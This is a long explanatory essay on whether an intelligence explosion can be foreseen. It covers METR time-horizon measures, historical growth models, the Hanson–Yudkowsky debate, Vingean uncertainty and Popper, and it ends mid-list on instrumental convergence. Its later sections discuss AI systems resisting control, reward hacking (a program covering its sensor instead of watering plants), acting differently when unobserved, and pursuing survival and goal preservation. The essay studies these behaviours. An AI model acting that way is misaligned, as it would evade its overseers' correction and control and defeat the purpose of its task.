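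The partial-credit curves give warning only if someone plots them before the jump, and Schaeffer and his colleagues were explaining jumps that had already happened. All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes the right ones. For example, a ten-step attack on a computer network does its damage only if all ten steps work, so its victims could face a sudden change even though the attackers' model had been improving smoothly for years.

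### Measures that stop working

A good measure can stop providing warning when models become too capable for it to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described this happening to METR's time horizon in March. The estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, so the interval covered more than a year of progress. METR had too few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and it had often estimated how long those tasks would take a person instead of timing someone.

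In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to the judgement researchers need, but only experts can mark them, which takes much longer than scoring by a program.

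The time horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise could partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale, although current models are well past the 2-to-30-minute stretch.

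The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's chart is therefore better for detecting a change of pace than for showing when AI has reached some dangerous level.

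A change of pace on benchmarks might still be weak evidence of a change in other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that companies had published on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmarks could therefore give a warning too early, as well as too late if models have outgrown the test.

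### What a stretch of data can settle

Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from even perfect measurements over a limited period. Whether growth becomes singular depends on its entire future course, and faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch.

The table shows three courses that start from a capability of 1. In the first, which is Ord's example, the monthly growth rate is 10% at month one and rises by ten points a month. In the second, the growth rate is 30% divided by the number of months left until month four, when capability becomes infinite. The third is the same as the first until month three, after which the growth rate stays at 30%.

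| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate keeps rising steadily | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| Singular growth | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.52 | Infinite |
| Growth rate stops rising | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 2.12 |

For the first three months, the figures never differ by more than 4%, far less than the error in any present measure of AI capability. In the singular case, capability is only 2.75 times its starting level when 100 hours remain. Ord thinks a minimum generation time would prevent the infinity but would not remove the difficulty. Near a borderline, all these loops behave differently depending on very small differences, and measurements of intelligence are rough.

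Ord still sees value in measurement, since high returns to research are evidence for an explosion and low returns are evidence against it. He also recommends watching how the returns change, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Governments could require the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from attempts that a computer can check. If a three-month round of development shrank to a week, that would be a serious warning whatever the capability curve looked like.

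### Whether the warning has already come

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defined one warning sign in advance, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected by the company to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that the pace had roughly doubled.

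A warning sign is more useful if people agree on it beforehand than if they recognise it only in hindsight. Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff includes a lack of obvious precursors, but nobody could fairly say that of one that began in 2027. His comparison with avalanches would hold up better. The doubling is a reason to think the slope is dangerous, but it is consistent with both a feedback loop that will level off and one that will run away, and it doesn't show when a takeoff would begin.

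People outside Anthropic also received much less of the warning than those inside, because the company withheld much of METR's evidence. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw it were still very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

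## Whether history offers any precedent

People who cannot read the warning signs can still ask how similar changes went in the past. Whether that helps depends on what makes the Singularity "unprecedented", and writers use the word in three ways:

- The change would be faster than any before it.
- It would affect more of life than any before it.
- It would have a new kind of cause, because something people had invented would take over the inventing.

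Speed alone is a poor reason to dismiss history, because growth has jumped to record rates at least twice before, with farming and then with industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the farming population doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting population had, and that the industrial economy then doubled about 60 times as fast as the farming one.

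| Candidate | Faster growth | Breadth of effects | New kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No clear change | Food, warmth, later metalworking | No |
| Farming | About 250 times | Nearly all of life | No |
| Printing | More books, but no clear jump in output | Learning, religion, politics | No, though it helped inventors |
| Industrial revolution | About 60 times | Nearly all of life | Partly, through organised science |
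| Nuclear weapons | No clear change | War and diplomacy | No |
| Rise of humans | Much faster adaptation than evolution allows | Almost every habitat on land | Yes, thought as well as natural selection |
| Origin of life | The first growth by copying | The whole surface of the planet | Yes, natural selection as well as chance |

### From fire to nuclear weapons

Hanson counts fire, writing and computers among the great innovations that did not change the growth rate of their era. Hunters who used fire, for example, still took about a quarter of a million years to double their numbers. Farming did change the growth rate, though the switch took a few thousand years.

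Printing is a closer match in one respect, because it helped people invent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a graph in which the number of books written in Europe turns sharply upward after the printing press. The press gave inventors more to read and a larger audience, but they still had to come up with the ideas themselves.

The industrial revolution cut the doubling time of world output from about 900 years to about 15 over a few centuries. Its cause is still disputed. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tentatively attributed it to science, in the sense of specialists building on one another's published results. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. If he is right, the industrial revolution changed how people invented things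 more than any earlier technology on the list had.

The first nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power, but they had no visible effect on economic growth. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson could not find the effect of any single technology in the figures.

None of these technologies invented anything. Computers have come closest, since engineers need them to lay out chips with billions of transistors, but until recently people made all the important decisions. That had started to change by 2026, with Claude leading some of Anthropic's research. The history of technology therefore supports the claim that the Singularity would have a new kind of cause. Earlier examples of such a cause are found only in biology.

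### The rise of humans and the origin of life

Yudkowsky thinks a graph of how quickly complex order appeared on Earth would have two sharp breaks, one for the start of life and one for human thought. Before life, a longer-burning star did not pass this trait on to other stars. The first replicator made copies of itself, some with errors, and the errors that improved copying became more common. Each improvement was a starting point for the next. In a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he argues that nobody could have foreseen this by extrapolating earlier trends. Predicting it would have required a model of what copying with errors can do.

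The origin of life is a good example of a new kind of cause, but it is a bad guide to how fast the Singularity might happen, because life took roughly three billion years to get from single cells to animals.

Vinge thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest analogy, because machines might outpace human thought as human thought outpaced natural selection. Yudkowsky illustrates how much faster thought is than evolution. A mutation that improves an animal's fitness by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or some 19,000 years for a species that breeds as slowly as humans. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

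The comparison between humans and other animals also applies to power. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees' survival now depends on people. Vinge thought that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

But the rise of humans is a single case, so nobody can tell which of its features would recur. Elephants and crows are also clever, but their intelligence has led to nothing comparable. People also know about the human case only because it turned out as it did. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses an estimate of 125,000 people a million years ago and a growth rate equivalent to about one extra person every three years. An observer at the time would have had little reason to single humans out.

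Evolution produced the human brain slowly and without a plan, whereas engineers choose their goals and can test a design before they use it. Brains reached roughly their present form perhaps 300,000 years ago, but people lived as hunters for nearly all the time since, and there were only about four million of them when farming began. The rise of humans is therefore better evidence that a more intelligent species can become dominant than that it does so suddenly.

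AI might advance much faster than human inventors did, because people can copy it in minutes and it could work on its own design. Human inventors couldn't redesign their brains, which stayed essentially the same throughout their progress. This is a good argument, but it is based on how AI works rather than on historical precedent.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson modelled 54 estimates of world output over two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. In his model, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually dominates it. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains, although he accepted that brain size does not measure output.

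| Growth mode | Starts to dominate | Doubling time | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | Within about a century | 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times |

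The last row assumes that the next speed-up will be the same size as one of the previous three. The result is less precise than Hanson suggested when he called it "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". When he modelled growth as a sum of four exponential curves, the fit was almost as good, but the estimates of the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years.

The model's 6.3-year doubling time for industry also looks wrong. Hanson explained that growth had not yet reached that rate because the world was still in the middle of a slow transition. At the transition's midpoint, 2020 in the model, growth should be about halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or 5.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. If 19 years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, the industrial economy grew only about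 48 times as fast as the farming economy. Repeating Hanson's calculation with these figures gives a next doubling time of 28, 46 or 145 days.

| Doubling time of the economy | Growth in 100 hours | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 38% | More than a trillionfold |
| 16 days | 20% | About 7 millionfold |
| 28 days | 11% | About 8,000-fold |
| 145 days | 2% | Nearly sixfold |
| 19 years | 0.04% | 3.7% |

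Even at the fastest of these rates, the economy would not come close to doubling within the 100 hours of Vinge's hard takeoff. It would also need time to reach that rate. Past transitions to faster growth each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, and by that pattern the next one could take more than a decade. In Hanson's example with a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks, growth picks up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

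Taken at face value, the economic precedent suggests that the transition would take years, after which output would double in weeks or months. Output would double in hours only after another transition, and if that one also made growth 140 to 250 times as fast, each doubling would take one to three hours. These figures are for the whole economy, though, and a few machines could become far more capable before output caught up.

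### A loop that has run before

Hanson's model describes the speed-ups but does not explain them. Kremer proposed a cause, using two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. And for most of history, population grew until it reached the limit that technology could feed. Together they give

growth rate of population = constant × population

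The growth exponent p is 2, so growth is singular. Population estimates roughly fit this for most of history. Population grew by about 0.0045% a year when there were 4 million people, 0.056% when there were 170 million, and 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact, those that started with more people had faster technological progress.

History therefore contains a self-reinforcing loop in which inventors produced the means to support more inventors. It weakened in the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. If machines did the inventing, companies could spend their profits on building more of them, and the loop might start again. It would also be faster, because a company can copy a trained machine far more quickly than parents can raise a child. Recursive self-improvement would also make the inventors themselves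 better, which Kremer's loop did not.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, let the data determine how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. In simplified form,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for things like wear and tear. Steady exponential growth corresponds to B = 0, and any B above 0 can lead to infinite output at a finite date. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55. The median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that it would never come was practically zero.

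Roodman meant the model as an outside view to set against the usual forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He did not expect infinite output. He points out that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than steady growth, because standard models produce steady growth only when economists build it in. But acceleration can end in collapse. In one of his simulations, output shot up and then fell to zero as production used up natural resources.

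Recent decades are the main evidence against the model, because growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind its predictions. With data up to 2000, the model's median date for reaching infinity was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved that date to 2047, so the predicted wait shortened by only three years in 19 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar problem with older data. Growth between 1300 and 1950 would have led people to expect an infinity in the late twentieth century.

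If output followed Roodman's curve, the change from ordinary life would not be sudden either. Without the random shocks, each doubling of output would take about a third of the time left before output became infinite. By the last 100 hours, output would already be more than a million times its 2019 level.

### How reliable the old figures are

Because no one counted people in 10,000 BC, scholars have often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people lived in by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Estimates of prehistoric output mostly come from these population figures, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence, so the output estimates are not separate evidence.

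Roodman tested the effect of data errors by shifting all the figures up or down in proportion to their uncertainty. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test accounts for errors that all go in one direction, but not for errors in the shape of the curve.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the old data show steady acceleration. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reports fitting a curve to population figures up to 1700. His range for the exponent B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He thinks hunting, farming and industrial societies may have grown for quite different reasons, in which case one equation for all of them would mean little.

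Paul Christiano replied that population growth must have sped up at some point. Population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before that, but on Kremer's figures it grew only about 42-fold, and those figures would have to be wildly wrong for the rate to have been constant. This arithmetic can't show whether growth sped up gradually or in one burst when farming spread. Roodman accepted that bursts were plausible, but added that they would not rule out something like a singularity, since Hanson's model consists of bursts and leads to an economy that doubles in weeks.

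Other economists find no steady acceleration in productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) concluded that productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not the same percentage, and that this amount has increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for this across countries and periods. If they are right, percentage growth slows between these breaks, and three breaks provide little basis for a forecast.

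### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about how far history can be trusted as a guide to machine intelligence. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

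Hanson favoured the outside view and wanted to forecast the next economic transition from the previous ones. This method has a good record in everyday forecasting. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year's date than by picturing this year's trips in detail.

Hanson also offered a test case for rapid self-improvement. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. They demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. Yet the team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because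 the tools did not improve the minds using them.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the outside view came from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship no longer held. According to the Lucas critique, a past pattern may not hold when its causes change, so a forecaster should model the causes.

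Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. If engineers double the power of chips every 18 months, and machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, it would be strange for the next doubling to still take 18 months. Such machines would do 18 months of human thinking in 47 seconds. Because building factories would take longer, Yudkowsky predicted only that progress would speed up, not that a new chip would arrive every minute. He said he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down instead.

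Hanson answered that anyone can invent concepts that seem to make sense of the distant future, so he wanted people to test new concepts on familiar cases, where they can find out whether the concepts work, before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Economists had applied their ideas about growth to many different events, but Yudkowsky had developed his concepts largely by himself, and few other researchers had tried them.

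The Lucas critique is a strong argument against extending Moore's law unchanged into an age of superintelligence. It is weaker against Hanson, who predicted a speed-up of more than a hundredfold and gave the old pattern a 25% to 50% chance of failing. But it does undermine the idea that the next speed-up should be about as large as earlier ones. Hanson's main scenario had computers running copies of human minds, which would add workers much as population growth once did. Yudkowsky thought faster or better-designed minds would matter far more, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher, but he admitted that he could not say how much more.

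### Choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view pick different reference classes and so get different answers.

| Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Computing power keeps growing at its old exponential rate |
| Farming and industry | Growth speeds up over some years, until output doubles in weeks or months |
| The first life and the first human minds | A break that earlier trends could not have revealed |
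| Past beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much happens |

Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law as the precedent for the Singularity, and Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry. An online commenter chose beliefs that a new world is coming, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Each of these classes has something in common with the Singularity, and there is no rule for deciding which resemblance matters most. People can choose a suitable class for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another. Yudkowsky thought the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones, should work less well when the new case differs more from the past cases than they differ from one another.

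His alternative has a similar weakness, because people also choose different causal models. He argued that they can at least check each cause in a model against evidence. Economists have since tested some of these causes by estimating the returns to research, but most of their ranges still include both a loop that speeds up and one that slows down. So far, studying the causes has not produced a narrower forecast than studying history.

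### Predicting things that have never happened

An unprecedented event can still be predictable, as the first Moon landing showed. Yudkowsky argues that people can calculate a result nobody has seen before if they understand each part of the problem precisely.

Fermi's reactor of 1942 is an even better example, because its past behaviour was misleading. Each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, so anyone who relied only on the graph would have expected it to level off again. But Fermi understood the reaction, and before the last pull he announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

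The first nuclear explosion also had no precedent, but physicists had expected one from theory for years. They were less sure how large it would be. Their bets before the test ranged from a complete failure to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was a little over 20,000 tons. They trusted the theory enough that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a different design, which they had never tested in full.

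Having many precedents does not guarantee a good forecast, as earthquakes show. The physicists succeeded because they had a tested theory of the causes, and there is no comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky hoped for answers to rough questions, such as whether a self-improving AI would speed up at all, but he did not expect anyone to calculate the start of an intelligence explosion as exactly as Fermi had calculated the reactor's.

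Fermi also had the advantage that uranium has no goals that could lead it to resist the control rods, whereas an AI with goals of its own might resist attempts to control it.

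## Whether anyone can predict what a smarter mind will do

A goal might make an AI harder to control than a pile of uranium, but it could also make the AI easier to predict. Someone who knows that a chess champion is trying to win can predict a good deal about how the game will end without knowing the champion's next move.

People might fail to predict when the Singularity comes, what course it takes or where it ends. These are separate questions, as a chess spectator may be almost certain who will win without knowing how long the game will last or which moves the players will make. People can at least check how past forecasts of the date have turned out. The deeper worry is about the course and the end, because smarter minds might take the world in directions that nobody had thought of. The arguments for this worry start from the smarter mind itself, the growth of knowledge, and the models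 that people use to forecast.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge ran into the problem as a young writer. After writing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, he wanted to write about the first human given the same enhancement. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected one attempt with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety.

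By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology carefully were all coming up against "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead. Now even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to lie on the far side of the wall. The argument behind the image has five steps:

1. To predict exactly what a mind will choose, a person has to work out the same choice.
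2. Anyone who can do that reliably can choose as well as that mind does.
3. So people cannot reliably predict the exact choices of a mind smarter than their own.
4. After the Singularity, the choices of smarter minds will determine what happens.
5. So people cannot predict what will happen.

The first three steps hold up well, with a few exceptions. A champion sometimes has only one sensible move, such as recapturing a piece, and a beginner can predict it. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superintelligence could not improve on it. Someone with a copy of a chess program can also predict its next move by running the copy, though this relies on a machine to make the prediction.

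The weak point is the last step, because people can often predict a result without predicting the choices that lead to it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A beginner watching a chess champion play a much weaker opponent can be far surer of the result than of almost any single move. If the beginner can guess one in three of the champion's moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a forty-move game is about one in 12 billion billion. But if the opponent's Elo rating is 1,800 points lower, roughly the gap between a world champion and a casual player, the rating formula puts the odds at more than 30,000 to 1 in the champion's favor.

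In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either player, because he can only pick the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

He gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he does not need to know where the drive starts.

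A commenter on the essay found nothing mysterious in this, because a thermostat works the same way. If someone sets it to 20°C, people can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is good. The result is predictable because the system reliably corrects its course towards a target, which even a very simple device can do. Intelligence matters because it lets a system reach its target despite more complicated obstacles.

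Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions but fairly sure of their result. Its main example compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities.

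The spectator therefore has exactly the same expectations of both players for any single move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the spectator could see, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator can hold both sets of beliefs only because nobody can work out in their head where every move leads.

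### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known real case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never played at that stage. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. One commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match, by four games to one.

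Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the professionals watching came to see such moves as creative. He attributes much of AlphaGo's success to its learned sense of which board patterns lead to victory. A spectator who knew that AlphaGo was the stronger player should have raised their estimate of its chances after seeing move 37, just as with Deep Blue. But before the match, Lee and many other professionals expected him to win easily. They knew AlphaGo's goal but predicted the wrong result because they misjudged its ability.

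In the fourth game, Lee made the surprising move. AlphaGo had also put the chance of his move 78 at about one in 10,000, and he went on to win. The stronger player usually wins, but it can lose, and it can fail to predict a weaker opponent's moves.

Chess and Go also have fixed rules and very few possible results. A beginner cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses this example to show that an agent can be unpredictable in one setting and quite predictable in a wider one. A superintelligence acting in the real world would not be confined by the rules of a game, and people might be unable even to list the possible outcomes.

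This was closer to what troubled Vinge. In a 2008 interview, later published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he leaned more than most people towards the view that nobody can see past the Singularity. He said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. But goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, while people can reason about minds in general, including minds unlike their own. Animals can also predict what people will do without understanding why. A dog knows that it will go for a walk when its owner picks up the lead, even though it doesn't know why the walk has to be at six.

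### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, whether or not machines become smarter than people. He was attacking theories such as Marx's, which claimed to have found laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument as Popper summarised it in 1957. Its core is short:

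1. What people come to know has a strong influence on history.
2. No scientific method can predict what scientists will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper considered the second premise decisive. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known how much people would later learn about growing food. McDonough adds that Marx undermined his own forecast, since capitalists could read his books and take steps to prevent a revolution. A warning about AI might likewise fail to come true if developers acted on it.

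*why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Popper's argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The essay concludes that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle. Popper was more careful than this. He allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and he ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

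The second premise also rules out fewer predictions than it seems to. People can often predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Mathematicians know that there are prime numbers larger than any yet found, and can be fairly sure that someone will find one in the next few decades, though they cannot say which. Similarly, someone might predict that AI systems will find better ways to train AI systems without being able to describe any of them.

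Critics of Popper's argument point to climate policy. Temperatures in 2100 depend partly on inventions nobody has made yet, but governments still use climate forecasts. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, which defends Popper, replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while forecasts of AI rest on trends, and trends stop. For example, a child's height at fifty can't be predicted by extending the growth of the first two years.

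This reply is only half right. Climate scientists use physical laws to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but no law gives the amount people will emit, so they make a separate forecast for each of several possible courses of emissions. AI forecasters can do the same, and Popper accepted conditional forecasts of this kind. AI forecasts are much less reliable, though, because no tested theory connects research effort with intelligence in the way that physics connects carbon dioxide with warming.

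Popper's argument applies as well to a forecast made in 1800 as to one about the Singularity. Superintelligence would make the problem worse mainly by producing new knowledge faster. If knowledge grew ten times as fast, a forecast that would once have stayed useful for twenty years might go out of date in two.

### Models learned in a human world

Vinge also had an argument about the models people use. He wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

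1. People learned the patterns they use in forecasting from a world in which humans made all the important decisions.
2. Many of those patterns exist because of how humans think and live.
3. After the Singularity, other minds would make many of the decisions.
4. So many familiar patterns might disappear, and nobody could be sure beforehand what would replace them.

This argument resembles the Lucas critique but applies to a whole society, not just to one economic policy. It is strong, but its second premise covers only many patterns, not all.

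| Pattern | Why it exists | After the Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| No signal travels faster than light | Physics | Unchanged, if present physics is right |
| People die without food and oxygen | Human biology | Unchanged for anyone with a human body |
| People buy more of a good when its price falls | Buyers have limited budgets | Likely to continue wherever budgets are limited |
| A company needs more staff to do much more work | Only people could do the work | Likely to disappear |
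| New drugs take about ten years to reach patients | Research, trials and regulation | Partly unknown, since trials in living patients take time |
| Wars often end when one side loses the will to fight | Fear, grief and exhaustion | Unknown for wars between machines |

Historians, economists and politicians rely most on patterns that depend on human minds, so losing those patterns would matter a great deal. But they would not all disappear at once, and some of the patterns that replaced them might be simpler. An economist might find it easier to predict a machine that consistently pursues one goal than a person who changes their mind.

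The main difficulty is that people can invent new models for a world run by machines but cannot test them until that world exists. The argument does support the milder claim Vinge made to his critics in 1998, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

### When nobody knows the goal

Predicting the end of a chess game is easy because everyone knows what the players want. If Yudkowsky did not know whether a friend driving him meant to take him to the airport or kidnap him, he could not use the friend's driving skill to predict where he would end up.

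A machine's intelligence would not reveal its goal either. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. It does not make prediction hopeless, in his view, because people could still learn something about a machine's aims in three ways:

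- **From its designers.** If people know who will build a machine and what they want it to do, and if the designers succeed, they can predict what it will pursue.
- **From its origin.** A machine made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them.
- **From aims that most goals have in common.** Whatever a machine wants in the end, it may need some of the same things along the way.

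Arbital adds a fourth source of evidence, the machine's past behavior. If its actions keep producing the same kind of result, that result may well be its goal. Relying on this evidence is dangerous because a machine might behave differently once it had more power or faced a new situation.

Designers strongly influence a machine's goals, but they do not always get what they intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several failures in simple systems. One program was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then stripped places that had few.

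The tomato example shows what can go wrong even when people know a program's goal. The program kept the number of visibly dry plants low, as anyone should have expected, but its designers hadn't thought about what else could produce that result. An unexpected way of winning at chess does no harm outside the game, but in the wider world the side effects could matter more than the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up the trials.

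Thorstad thinks a system that understands language well would be much less likely to make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and explained that the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is fair evidence that designers no longer have to spell out everything they care about. It is weaker evidence about how a system will act, because a system can give the right answer in a conversation and still do something else when working on a task with nobody watching.

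### Aims that many goals have in common

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all advanced AI systems would share certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately prevented it. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would help with so many different goals. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them if it stayed switched on and had more computers.

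Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns, although nobody has a natural desire to do so. They file because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of most of their many different goals.

The thesis partly reverses Vinge's argument. A smarter agent is more likely to notice which steps would help it, so greater intelligence should make some of its behaviour easier to predict. Arbital even says that people may be surer of such an agent's strategies than of its goals. For example, someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

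Even the aims on the list have exceptions. An agent normally has a reason to protect its goals, since a later version with different goals would not carry out the present ones. But Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

Thorstad's main objection is that people draw too much from the thesis. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

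1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
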